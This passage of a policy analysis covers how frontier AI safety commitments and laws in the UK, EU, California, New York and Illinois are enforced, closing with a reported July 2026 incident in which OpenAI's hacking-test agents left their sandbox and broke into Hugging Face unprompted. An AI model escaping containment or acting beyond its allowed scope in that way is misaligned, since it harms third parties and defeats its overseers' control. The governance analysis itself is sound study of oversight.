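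The remaining weakness is that the developer hires the auditor. The ban on fees that depend on findings prevents the most blatant influence, but an auditor who wants next year's contract can still interpret "substantially complied" generously. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of a federal law, would limit developers' choice to auditors licensed by CAISI.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers the draft stricter than the EU AI Act, which lets manufacturers declare that their own products conform. That comparison fits the EU's rules for high-risk products better than its rules for frontier models, where the code already calls for outside evaluators.

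In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations asked the US Senate to require both independent evaluations and audits, and to let the government set the safety standards (ARI, 2026). Government standards would change the value of an audit, because an auditor following the same procedure as in Illinois would be checking the company against a danger threshold that the company had not chosen for itself.

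### Should AISI's access have the force of law?

The Labour Party promised "binding regulation" in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but has governed since then without bringing in such a law. Rough points out that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but by mid-October they had not used the power.

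Pressure to go further grew after the summer's incidents. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law patchy and noted that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation.

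The government responded on 12 October with measures set out in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said it would look for ways to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it to better protect hospitals and utilities from AI, including systems that evade human oversight. It would also consider how organisations should identify and report near misses, and prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents. The minister told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This is advice in Britain, but the EU code makes nearly the same statement a commitment that a regulator can follow up.

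In his speech that day, Narayan compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that earlier factory laws had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison is good, but it also counts against the government's present arrangement, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill and Britain's frontier AI inspectors have no law giving them equivalent access.

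The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in how the UK's framework writes, monitors and enforces rules. Nobody has defined which risks are acceptable, and developers are not required to report incidents. The state has no statutory right to see a model, no independent check on developers' safety claims and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, and it proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

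The committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator. It credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and skilled staff and wants to protect both, which is an argument for giving any new powers to a separate regulator. Today a company can give AISI access to a model without safeguards and not create evidence for a fine. If AISI could punish companies, their lawyers would want a say in what the testers see. Even a separate regulator would not reassure companies if it received every test result. It might have to promise not to ask for AISI's findings routinely, as the US Food and Drug Administration did for the findings of laboratories' internal quality units.

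A tester without legal powers can also work quickly. AISI has been testing models since its early days as the AI Safety Institute, whereas the AI Office could not compel anyone to cooperate until August 2026. AISI can also replace a test that has become too easy for current models without amending a rule.

The best evidence against relying on voluntary access is from September, when AISI lost access to several important models within a month and could not appeal to anyone. A developer could also refuse access when it has the most to hide. An institute that depends on invitations has a motive to soften its findings, although there is little sign of that in AISI's report on Astra, whose title names the model and its attacks.

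However, a law might not have restored the access. The White House made the request, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, as the EU in effect can, but a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might just have delayed its British launch. The power would be more useful against a company reluctant for its own reasons, because such a company would have to weigh a test against losing British customers.

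AISI does have influence through its warnings to government. On 29 November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and published the letter the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In the passages that Burnham read to a committee of senior MPs, they warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it.

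Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and he suggested to the MPs that those experts might work inside the companies. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluations and asked them to be transparent. Another £500 million from the Budget will go to frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services.

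He did not announce a bill on frontier AI. At the start of December 2026, the government says it will "legislate wherever necessary", in Narayan's words, but the only relevant bill it has promised to pass is the one on cyber security. That bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and will also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report the attack. The company that trained the agent would have no such duty merely because it was the developer, and AISI would still need the company's permission to test the model.

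## Enforcement without state penalties: the voluntary period

In 2023 and 2024, a company that broke a safety promise risked no fine under any law on frontier AI. But journalists could still embarrass it, staff could leave, customers could go elsewhere, and legislators could respond with a statute. Binding laws have since taken effect in the EU and California, so the record of these softer pressures mostly covers a period that has ended.

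### What could make a company keep its word

Bad publicity works best when outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that the policy restricted criticism of the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

Publicity can't enforce a voluntary rule if nobody notices when the company changes it. In February 2025, Google removed limits on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The accompanying blog post did not mention the removal, as Senator Markey's office (2025) complained in a letter to the company. People noticed because the old principles were public. If a company relaxed an unpublished rule, hardly anyone outside the company would know.

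Employees would know if a developer broke its voluntary commitments, and the developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. But staff who speak up may lose their jobs, and some have signed agreements not to criticise the company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised Meta for enforcing such an agreement.

Investors and business customers have a financial reason to care about safety, since a dangerous model can bring lawsuits, but they bear only a small part of the risk. A bank that buys a coding assistant will probably pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its data, but not for one that refuses to help terrorists with a biological attack, since the victims could be anybody.

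Competition between developers can raise or lower safety standards. If one company adopts a strict rule, its rivals can no longer call the rule impractical, and they may copy it to attract staff or reassure governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks and calculated that a hypothetical company matching the best of them on every point would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that companies could still adopt much from one another. Several companies also measured their risks relative to competitors, which would let them all lower their standards together.

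The industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, publishes technical reports and helps its members share information about threats. Unlike the National Association of Securities Dealers in 1968, it does not inspect its members.

The threat of legislation gives companies a reason to show that a law is unnecessary. That threat weakens when legislators lose interest. Peter Kyle, later Britain's technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI while it tried to align itself with the Trump administration, TIME reported. Companies still faced a real threat of legislation in the European Union and California.

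Finally, a public promise can have legal force even if no AI law mentions it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and to affect what they choose. A first case usually ends in an order on the company's future conduct, with a fine only if the company violates it. In 2011, the Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then making some of it public. Facebook settled and accepted such an order, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

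The same law could apply to an AI developer that advertised outside testing of every model and then skipped it, since a hospital might well have chosen the model because of that testing. A promise to pause training at some distant threshold is a harder case, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis. The company could also say that it meant the promise when it made it and later changed its policy openly. The Commission used its powers over deceptive and unfair practices for its 2026 inquiries into AI developers, but during the voluntary period this law was mostly a potential means of enforcement.

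### Did companies keep their promises?

Whether companies kept their promises is a separate question from whether the promises were good. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, graded only what the frameworks said. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, did some of both when it assessed the Seoul commitments.

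| | Wang and colleagues | The Midas Project | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they assessed | Public evidence that companies kept their White House commitments | Whether companies published the policies they promised at Seoul, and how good these were | The content of published safety frameworks |
| Sample | 16 companies, with evidence up to the end of 2024 | 16 companies, at the deadline of 10 February 2025 | 12 companies' frameworks |
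| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Letter grades | 65 weighted criteria |
| Overall result | Mean 53%; from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | Ten companies fell short on at least one component; six got an F; the best grade was B- (Anthropic) | Median 18%; from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Best area | Marking AI-generated content, 92% | Several policies addressed serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Reducing risks, median 21% |
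| Worst area | Security of model weights, 17% | Vague and incomplete risk thresholds | Identifying risks, median 16% |

The 53% average does not mean that companies broke about half of their promises to the White House. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company could have guarded its weights carefully and said nothing about it, for good reasons. Eleven of the 16 got a zero on weight security, including some, such as Palantir, that mostly don't develop models of their own. (Wang and colleagues also give the average for weight security as 22.9%. That cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and a top score of two thirds the average could not exceed 21%.)

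The highest average score, for marking audio and images from AI models, is also misleading because companies that made no such models passed the tests automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still the highest score for any commitment.

Scores varied widely between indicators. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with governments, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Half of the companies scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, although rewards for such reports work better when more people know about them.

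The largest developers scored above average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may not explain the gap, because the members also had more staff, more at stake, and commitments that suited their business better. The scores also don't show whether companies changed their behaviour because of their commitments or would have done the same anyway.

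Two of the researchers scored every company independently and at first agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. They disagreed largely because the commitments were vague. It is unclear, for example, how much work satisfies a promise to "advance privacy".

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. Sixteen companies made it at the summit and four joined later. The deadline seems to have helped, since the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). But eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing of the kind, while IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, according to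 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### Were the promises any good?

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a proposal for AI risk management that drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They checked each framework for elements such as a stated limit on acceptable risk, a plan for finding unexpected dangers, and an executive responsible for risk.

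Most companies scored close to zero on finding previously unidentified risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks did better on some practical safeguards, but for loss of control they mostly described research the companies hoped to do.

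The graders admit that the standard was demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. One grader, Siméon Campos, had also helped write the proposal behind the criteria. A less demanding standard would have produced higher scores, but any company that had given no number for tolerable risk would still have lacked one.

The frameworks' low quality also makes compliance hard to judge. Many said a company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, so the company could carry on without breaking its promise. Wang and colleagues could turn the White House commitments into yes-or-no questions, but a pledge to consider something would almost always get a yes.

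### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report, and offered the model to all its free users within days. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. She said Google would publish a model card (a document describing a model and its tests) at the full launch. Fortune (2025) reported six days later that critics thought the lack of a report broke promises Google had made to the US government and at the Seoul summit.

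The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with detailed results, concluding that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but was not yet dangerous. This time Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them or say whether AISI was among them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and others had tested the model. It named three of the others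 to TIME and said AISI had received the model only after the release.

PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, made two accusations in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The weaker one was that Google published its test results too late. The Seoul commitments set no deadline, and PauseAI itself wrote only that Google had violated their spirit. But Google's excuse that the release was experimental was also weak, because hundreds of millions of people could use it.

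PauseAI's other accusation is much harder for Google to answer. Signatories had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments helped to assess their models. Google did not answer when Fortune asked about AISI in April, and it gave the explanation only in late August. An explanation five months after the release, and only after a public accusation, is a poor way to keep the promise, even if Google could argue that it had no deadline.

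Other companies were also slow to publish safety reports. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July, by the time of the letter. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby, in London. Public pressure eventually led Google to disclose some names, but it did not get AISI access to the model before the release.

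### What changed by 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published grades for nine companies. Seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades can't be compared with the 2025 percentages because they also cover subjects such as military work and performance on safety tests.

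More important for this period, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Companies had done better at publishing frameworks. These four and xAI had all published and updated theirs, though Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had still published none two years after Seoul. Mistral has signed the EU code, so the AI Office may receive a framework that the public can't see.

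Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. Both points are good reasons to put little weight on the difference between a C and a D. They matter less for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new frameworks. It is harder to establish whether companies follow their current frameworks. Anthropic told the institute that it had substantially implemented its framework, but the institute could not verify such answers.

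### Failure, or a first draft of the law?

Critics conclude that voluntary commitments failed because nobody could punish a company for breaking them. The eight missing frameworks support this view. Publishing a document by a certain date is a clear duty, and the threat of a fine would probably have led companies to publish most of them.

The lack of penalties does less to explain why companies abandoned their promises to pause. SB 53 would not have prevented this, since it lets companies rewrite their frameworks. In the Gemini case, even a regulator that could fine Google would have had to enforce a commitment that set no deadline. Penalties alone would not have fixed much of the trouble, which came from rules that were vague and easy to withdraw.

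Defenders of the voluntary period can argue that company frameworks helped legislators write rules. Within about two years of Anthropic's first policy, a dozen companies had frameworks, and both California and the EU code had made such documents part of their rules. California's legislators would have found it much harder to write their list of ten topics if no company had written a framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a few jurisdictions turning some of these practices into legal requirements, while most risk management remained voluntary.

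This is a good defence of the voluntary period as a way of writing rules, but the laws also inherited some of its weaknesses. California still lets companies choose their own danger thresholds, which Stelling and colleagues found poorly defined in the companies' frameworks. The EU code at least retains the Seoul commitment not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable.

Enforcement was weak during the voluntary period. Outside pressure could get a company to release a late report or a list of testers, which did the company little harm. It did not stop four leading developers from weakening their promises to pause, which could have made them fall behind competitors. OpenAI did apply its critical threshold to Astra in 2026, but SB 53 was in force by then, so publicity may not have been the reason.

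## Enforcement by state authorities

California's attorney general has been able to sue frontier developers under SB 53 since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine them under the AI Act since August. Enforcement in New York and Illinois will start in January 2027. No British authority can fine a developer over the safety of a frontier model or order the model off the market.

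| Regime | Largest fine for breaking a safety duty | Fine for a missing or false disclosure statement | Orders about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No such statement | Only through a court |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1,000 a day | Only through a court |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | $1,000 a day | Only through a court |
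| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No such statement | Add safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| United Kingdom | None | None | None |

### California: one possible plaintiff

The penalty section of SB 53, as published in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), covers four kinds of breach:

- failing to publish or send a required document
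- making a banned false or misleading statement
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with one's own safety framework

Only California's attorney general can bring a case under the penalty section of SB 53. A court sets the penalty, up to $1 million, based on the severity of the violation. The section applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident faces no fine under it. It also does not list carelessness as a violation, although the legislature's findings state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

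Some breaches are much easier to prove than others. For a late incident report, the attorney general mostly needs to establish when the company discovered the incident. False statements are harder. A California Legislature analysis of the bill lists late amendments that exempted statements a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. (The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.)

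A case about a safety framework can depend on what the company meant by its wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against a model going rogue that its framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability.

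In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. It is unsettled whether they would do the same with a safety framework. If they don't, a company that writes a vague framework can later choose the reading that suits it.

SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. To get an order that changes what a company does, the attorney general has to turn to older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53, but a court can also order the company to stop the practice. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under this law and public nuisance law in November.

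Employees can themselves sue a company that retaliates against them for whistleblowing. They can win their lawyers' fees and a court order against the company, but not damages (Regulatory Oversight, *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements*, 2025).

A developer can contest a penalty at trial and on appeal, or it can challenge the statute itself. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to LawAI, a legal research group, xAI argues that the data are trade secrets and that forcing it to disclose them takes its property without compensation. It also relies on the First Amendment. A district court denied the company's request, and the case went to the federal appeals court for the region, where the Open Markets Institute joined a brief supporting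 California. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets, but the free-speech argument could still apply because SB 53 also works largely by requiring companies to publish information.

### New York and Illinois: small fines from an agency, large ones from a court

In New York, the Department of Financial Services (DFS) and the attorney general enforce separate penalties. After notice and a hearing, the DFS office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the office can also recover a developer's unpaid share of its running costs, and it will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

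New York's attorney general handles the more serious breaches, which fall into four categories much like California's. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and private parties cannot sue under the act. Because repeat violations carry a higher fine, a company has some reason to settle its first case without admitting a violation.

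Dividing the work between DFS and the attorney general could enforce reporting rules better than it enforces safety. DFS cannot fine a developer, even if its staff conclude that the developer has broken its framework. The attorney general's lawyers must decide whether to spend a year or more on a case worth at most $1 million. But DFS can write rules about reporting, and a developer that breaks a precise rule is easier to sue.

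Illinois will also charge developers $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement or filing a false one, and the state emergency agency will collect the money. METR adds that failing to get the yearly audit is a violation that carries the law's larger civil penalties.

### What the Commission can order

The European Commission both investigates and decides cases. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company without a court's permission, and that its powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

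A case can start from an incident report, a complaint by a company that builds on the model, or an alert from the Commission's panel of experts. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke a safety duty, refused to supply information, supplied misleading information, refused access for an evaluation, or ignored a corrective measure. The maximum fine is the same for each, so a developer gains little by hiding documents to avoid a fine for what is in them.

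Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with certain duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be liable for the full fine.

The hypothetical developer discussed earlier set its limit for cyberattacks at an 80% success rate and released its model to everybody. The AI Office could first ask why it chose that figure. If the answers were inadequate, the office could run its own tests. If those raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission could ask the developer to check users' identities before giving them access. It would probably demand the model's withdrawal only if that failed. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission demands safeguards but doesn't expressly require one before it demands a withdrawal, though a court would surely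 expect good evidence for the harsher measure.

The developer can also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. Many cases will probably end this way because the Commission prefers dialogue, and the company would then help set the terms it must follow.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. The company can appeal the fine to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Such appeals can be very slow. In one competition case, the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022.

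### The arithmetic of deterrence

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million, in the EU. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The developer takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes and $600 million in about eleven days.

The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. California's cap is the same for every developer, so it is forty times as large a share of revenue for a developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold as for one with $20 billion.

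The gap could be smaller if California counted many violations. In the earlier example, a framework required two approvals for every copy of the model weights, and engineers made 12 copies with only one approval each. SB 53's penalty section doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat this as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as twelve, with a maximum of $12 million.

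The maximum fine isn't what a company should expect to pay, however. The usual measure is the expected penalty, which is the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size:

expected penalty = probability of sanction × size of sanction

A company pays a penalty only if an authority learns of its breach, pursues the case and wins. In an invented example, an authority learns of 40% of breaches, pursues a quarter of those and wins half of the cases it pursues, so the probability of a sanction is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5%. The developer in this example would gain $10 million, which is less than five hours of its revenue, by skipping a safeguard and releasing its model sooner.

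| Sanction | Size | Expected penalty at 5% | Probability needed to cancel a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine at the ceiling | $600 million | $30 million | 1.7% |
| EU fine at a tenth of the ceiling | $60 million | $3 million | 17% |
| SB 53, twelve violations | $12 million | $600,000 | 83% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $50,000 | Impossible |

A $600 million fine would make the breach unprofitable even if the Commission caught only one offender in fifty. If it fined only one in a hundred, the expected penalty would be $6 million and the company would still profit from the breach. If it also set the fine at a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty would fall to $600,000. A regulator that can impose huge fines but almost never does may therefore deter less than one that reliably imposes moderate fines.

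Under New York's law, a developer could expect to pay more for failing to file a disclosure statement than for a first breach of its safety framework. The DFS office can see from its own list that a statement is missing, so a sanction is nearly certain, and at $1,000 a day, a year's delay costs $365,000. If a first breach of the framework has a 5% chance of drawing a $1 million penalty, its expected cost is $50,000.

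The calculation leaves out some reasons companies might comply. A lawsuit takes up managers' time, adds legal fees and can make embarrassing documents public, and some companies would obey the law anyway. But the calculation also leaves out reasons to expect less deterrence, such as the years a company can spend appealing before it pays.

If a quarter of the developer's revenue came from the EU, withdrawing the model there for three months would cost it $1.25 billion, about twice the maximum fine. Withdrawal would also cut off businesses and public services that depend on the model, and the US government would probably object. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that if a regulator's only serious sanction is too drastic for ordinary offences, companies learn that the regulator won't use it. They recommended a range of sanctions, from persuasion up to the most severe. The Commission has such a range,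 with requests for information and safeguards at the lower end, but it has had its powers for only four months, so nobody can yet estimate how often it will use the more severe sanctions.

SB 53 gives the attorney general one modest sanction and no stronger one. With a 5% chance of winning, even the original maximum of $10 million would have meant an expected penalty of $500,000. The attorney general would still have had to win far more often to deter the hypothetical developer.

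### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second and simpler accusation against OpenAI. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks (cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that three later releases had no published tiers: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

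OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it still called the foundation of its approach.

This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks. OpenAI had tested Astra for them and put the model at its highest level, so little information was lost by omitting a tier. The answer works less well for loss of control, which, according to Midas, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks and to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under them. OpenAI would therefore have to explain either why it published no summary, if it had assigned a loss-of-control tier privately, or why it hadn't assigned one as its framework promised.

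Under SB 53, only the attorney general's office can put that question to a court. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, can compare two public documents and tell a journalist that they don't match, but he cannot demand OpenAI's internal assessments, and the attorney general doesn't have to act on his analysis. In February, the office declined to confirm or deny any investigation of the first allegation but said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

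California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to Xinhua. This was the nearest thing to an official response to the missing tiers that autumn, though the investigation was broader. The suit that followed was about the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the older laws, not SB 53. There seems to have been no separate case over the missing tiers.

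Money may be part of the reason. If each release counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. If each missing tier counted, the maximum would be $12 million, and the state would have to win a new and uncertain argument about which of OpenAI's documents is binding.

Leaving enforcement to one office spares developers many weak lawsuits from competitors and campaigners, and makes consistent readings of the law more likely. But the office can fail to pursue a good complaint because it is busy or lacks expertise. Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. These hires should help with the lack of expertise.

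### The federal challenge to state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. Congress has not passed a law that preempts SB 53 or its counterparts, but the Trump administration has tried to get a similar result by other means.

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the US attorney general to form a task force that does nothing except contest AI laws passed by the states. Under the same order, a state cannot get some of the federal money for broadband if its AI laws count as "onerous". The task force can argue in court that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules, but the order itself does not cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days, according to Broadband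 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

Federal agencies have also tried to preempt state AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission suggested in September 2025 that it might use its own authority to do so. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea in a letter that December, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

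This pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado's act mainly covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had decided, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based largely on notices to the public. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The frontier laws may be harder to replace this way because they require less of companies, but Davis Wright Tremaine considers those of California and New York possible "prime targets".

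The administration accepts government power over frontier models in principle. CSIS reports that the administration used export controls on 12 June 2026 to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. No American state has restricted access to a frontier model in this way.

Congress could settle the matter. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

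The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do. Much would depend on whether "new" applies to existing laws.

Trahan's summary of 19 November proposes a different rule, "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal law would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California would lose its 15-day one. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster but less detailed reports, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether such a law is "more protective".

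Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes the House version of the bill more likely to set a floor. To become law, the bill would normally also have to pass the Senate and be signed by a president who has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. For now SB 53 remains enforceable, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January.

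## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in under each regime

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Some of its agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, and that another was more powerful and unreleased.

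The agents got into five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement, which Xinhua summarised. There are no known injuries. The break-in did little damage but gave good reason to worry about what such agents might do next. Laws that define incidents by their damage handle such cases badly.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents begin the attack, which lasts about two and a half days |
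| 16 July | Hugging Face, having stopped the intrusion, announces it without naming OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 2 August | The European Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 3 August | A coalition of 15 states demands answers from OpenAI |
| 10 August | A California official says the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
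| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports on the break-in |
| 11 September | The Commission warns that it can recall models |
| 30 September | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but there is no sign that any authority had detected the attack independently.

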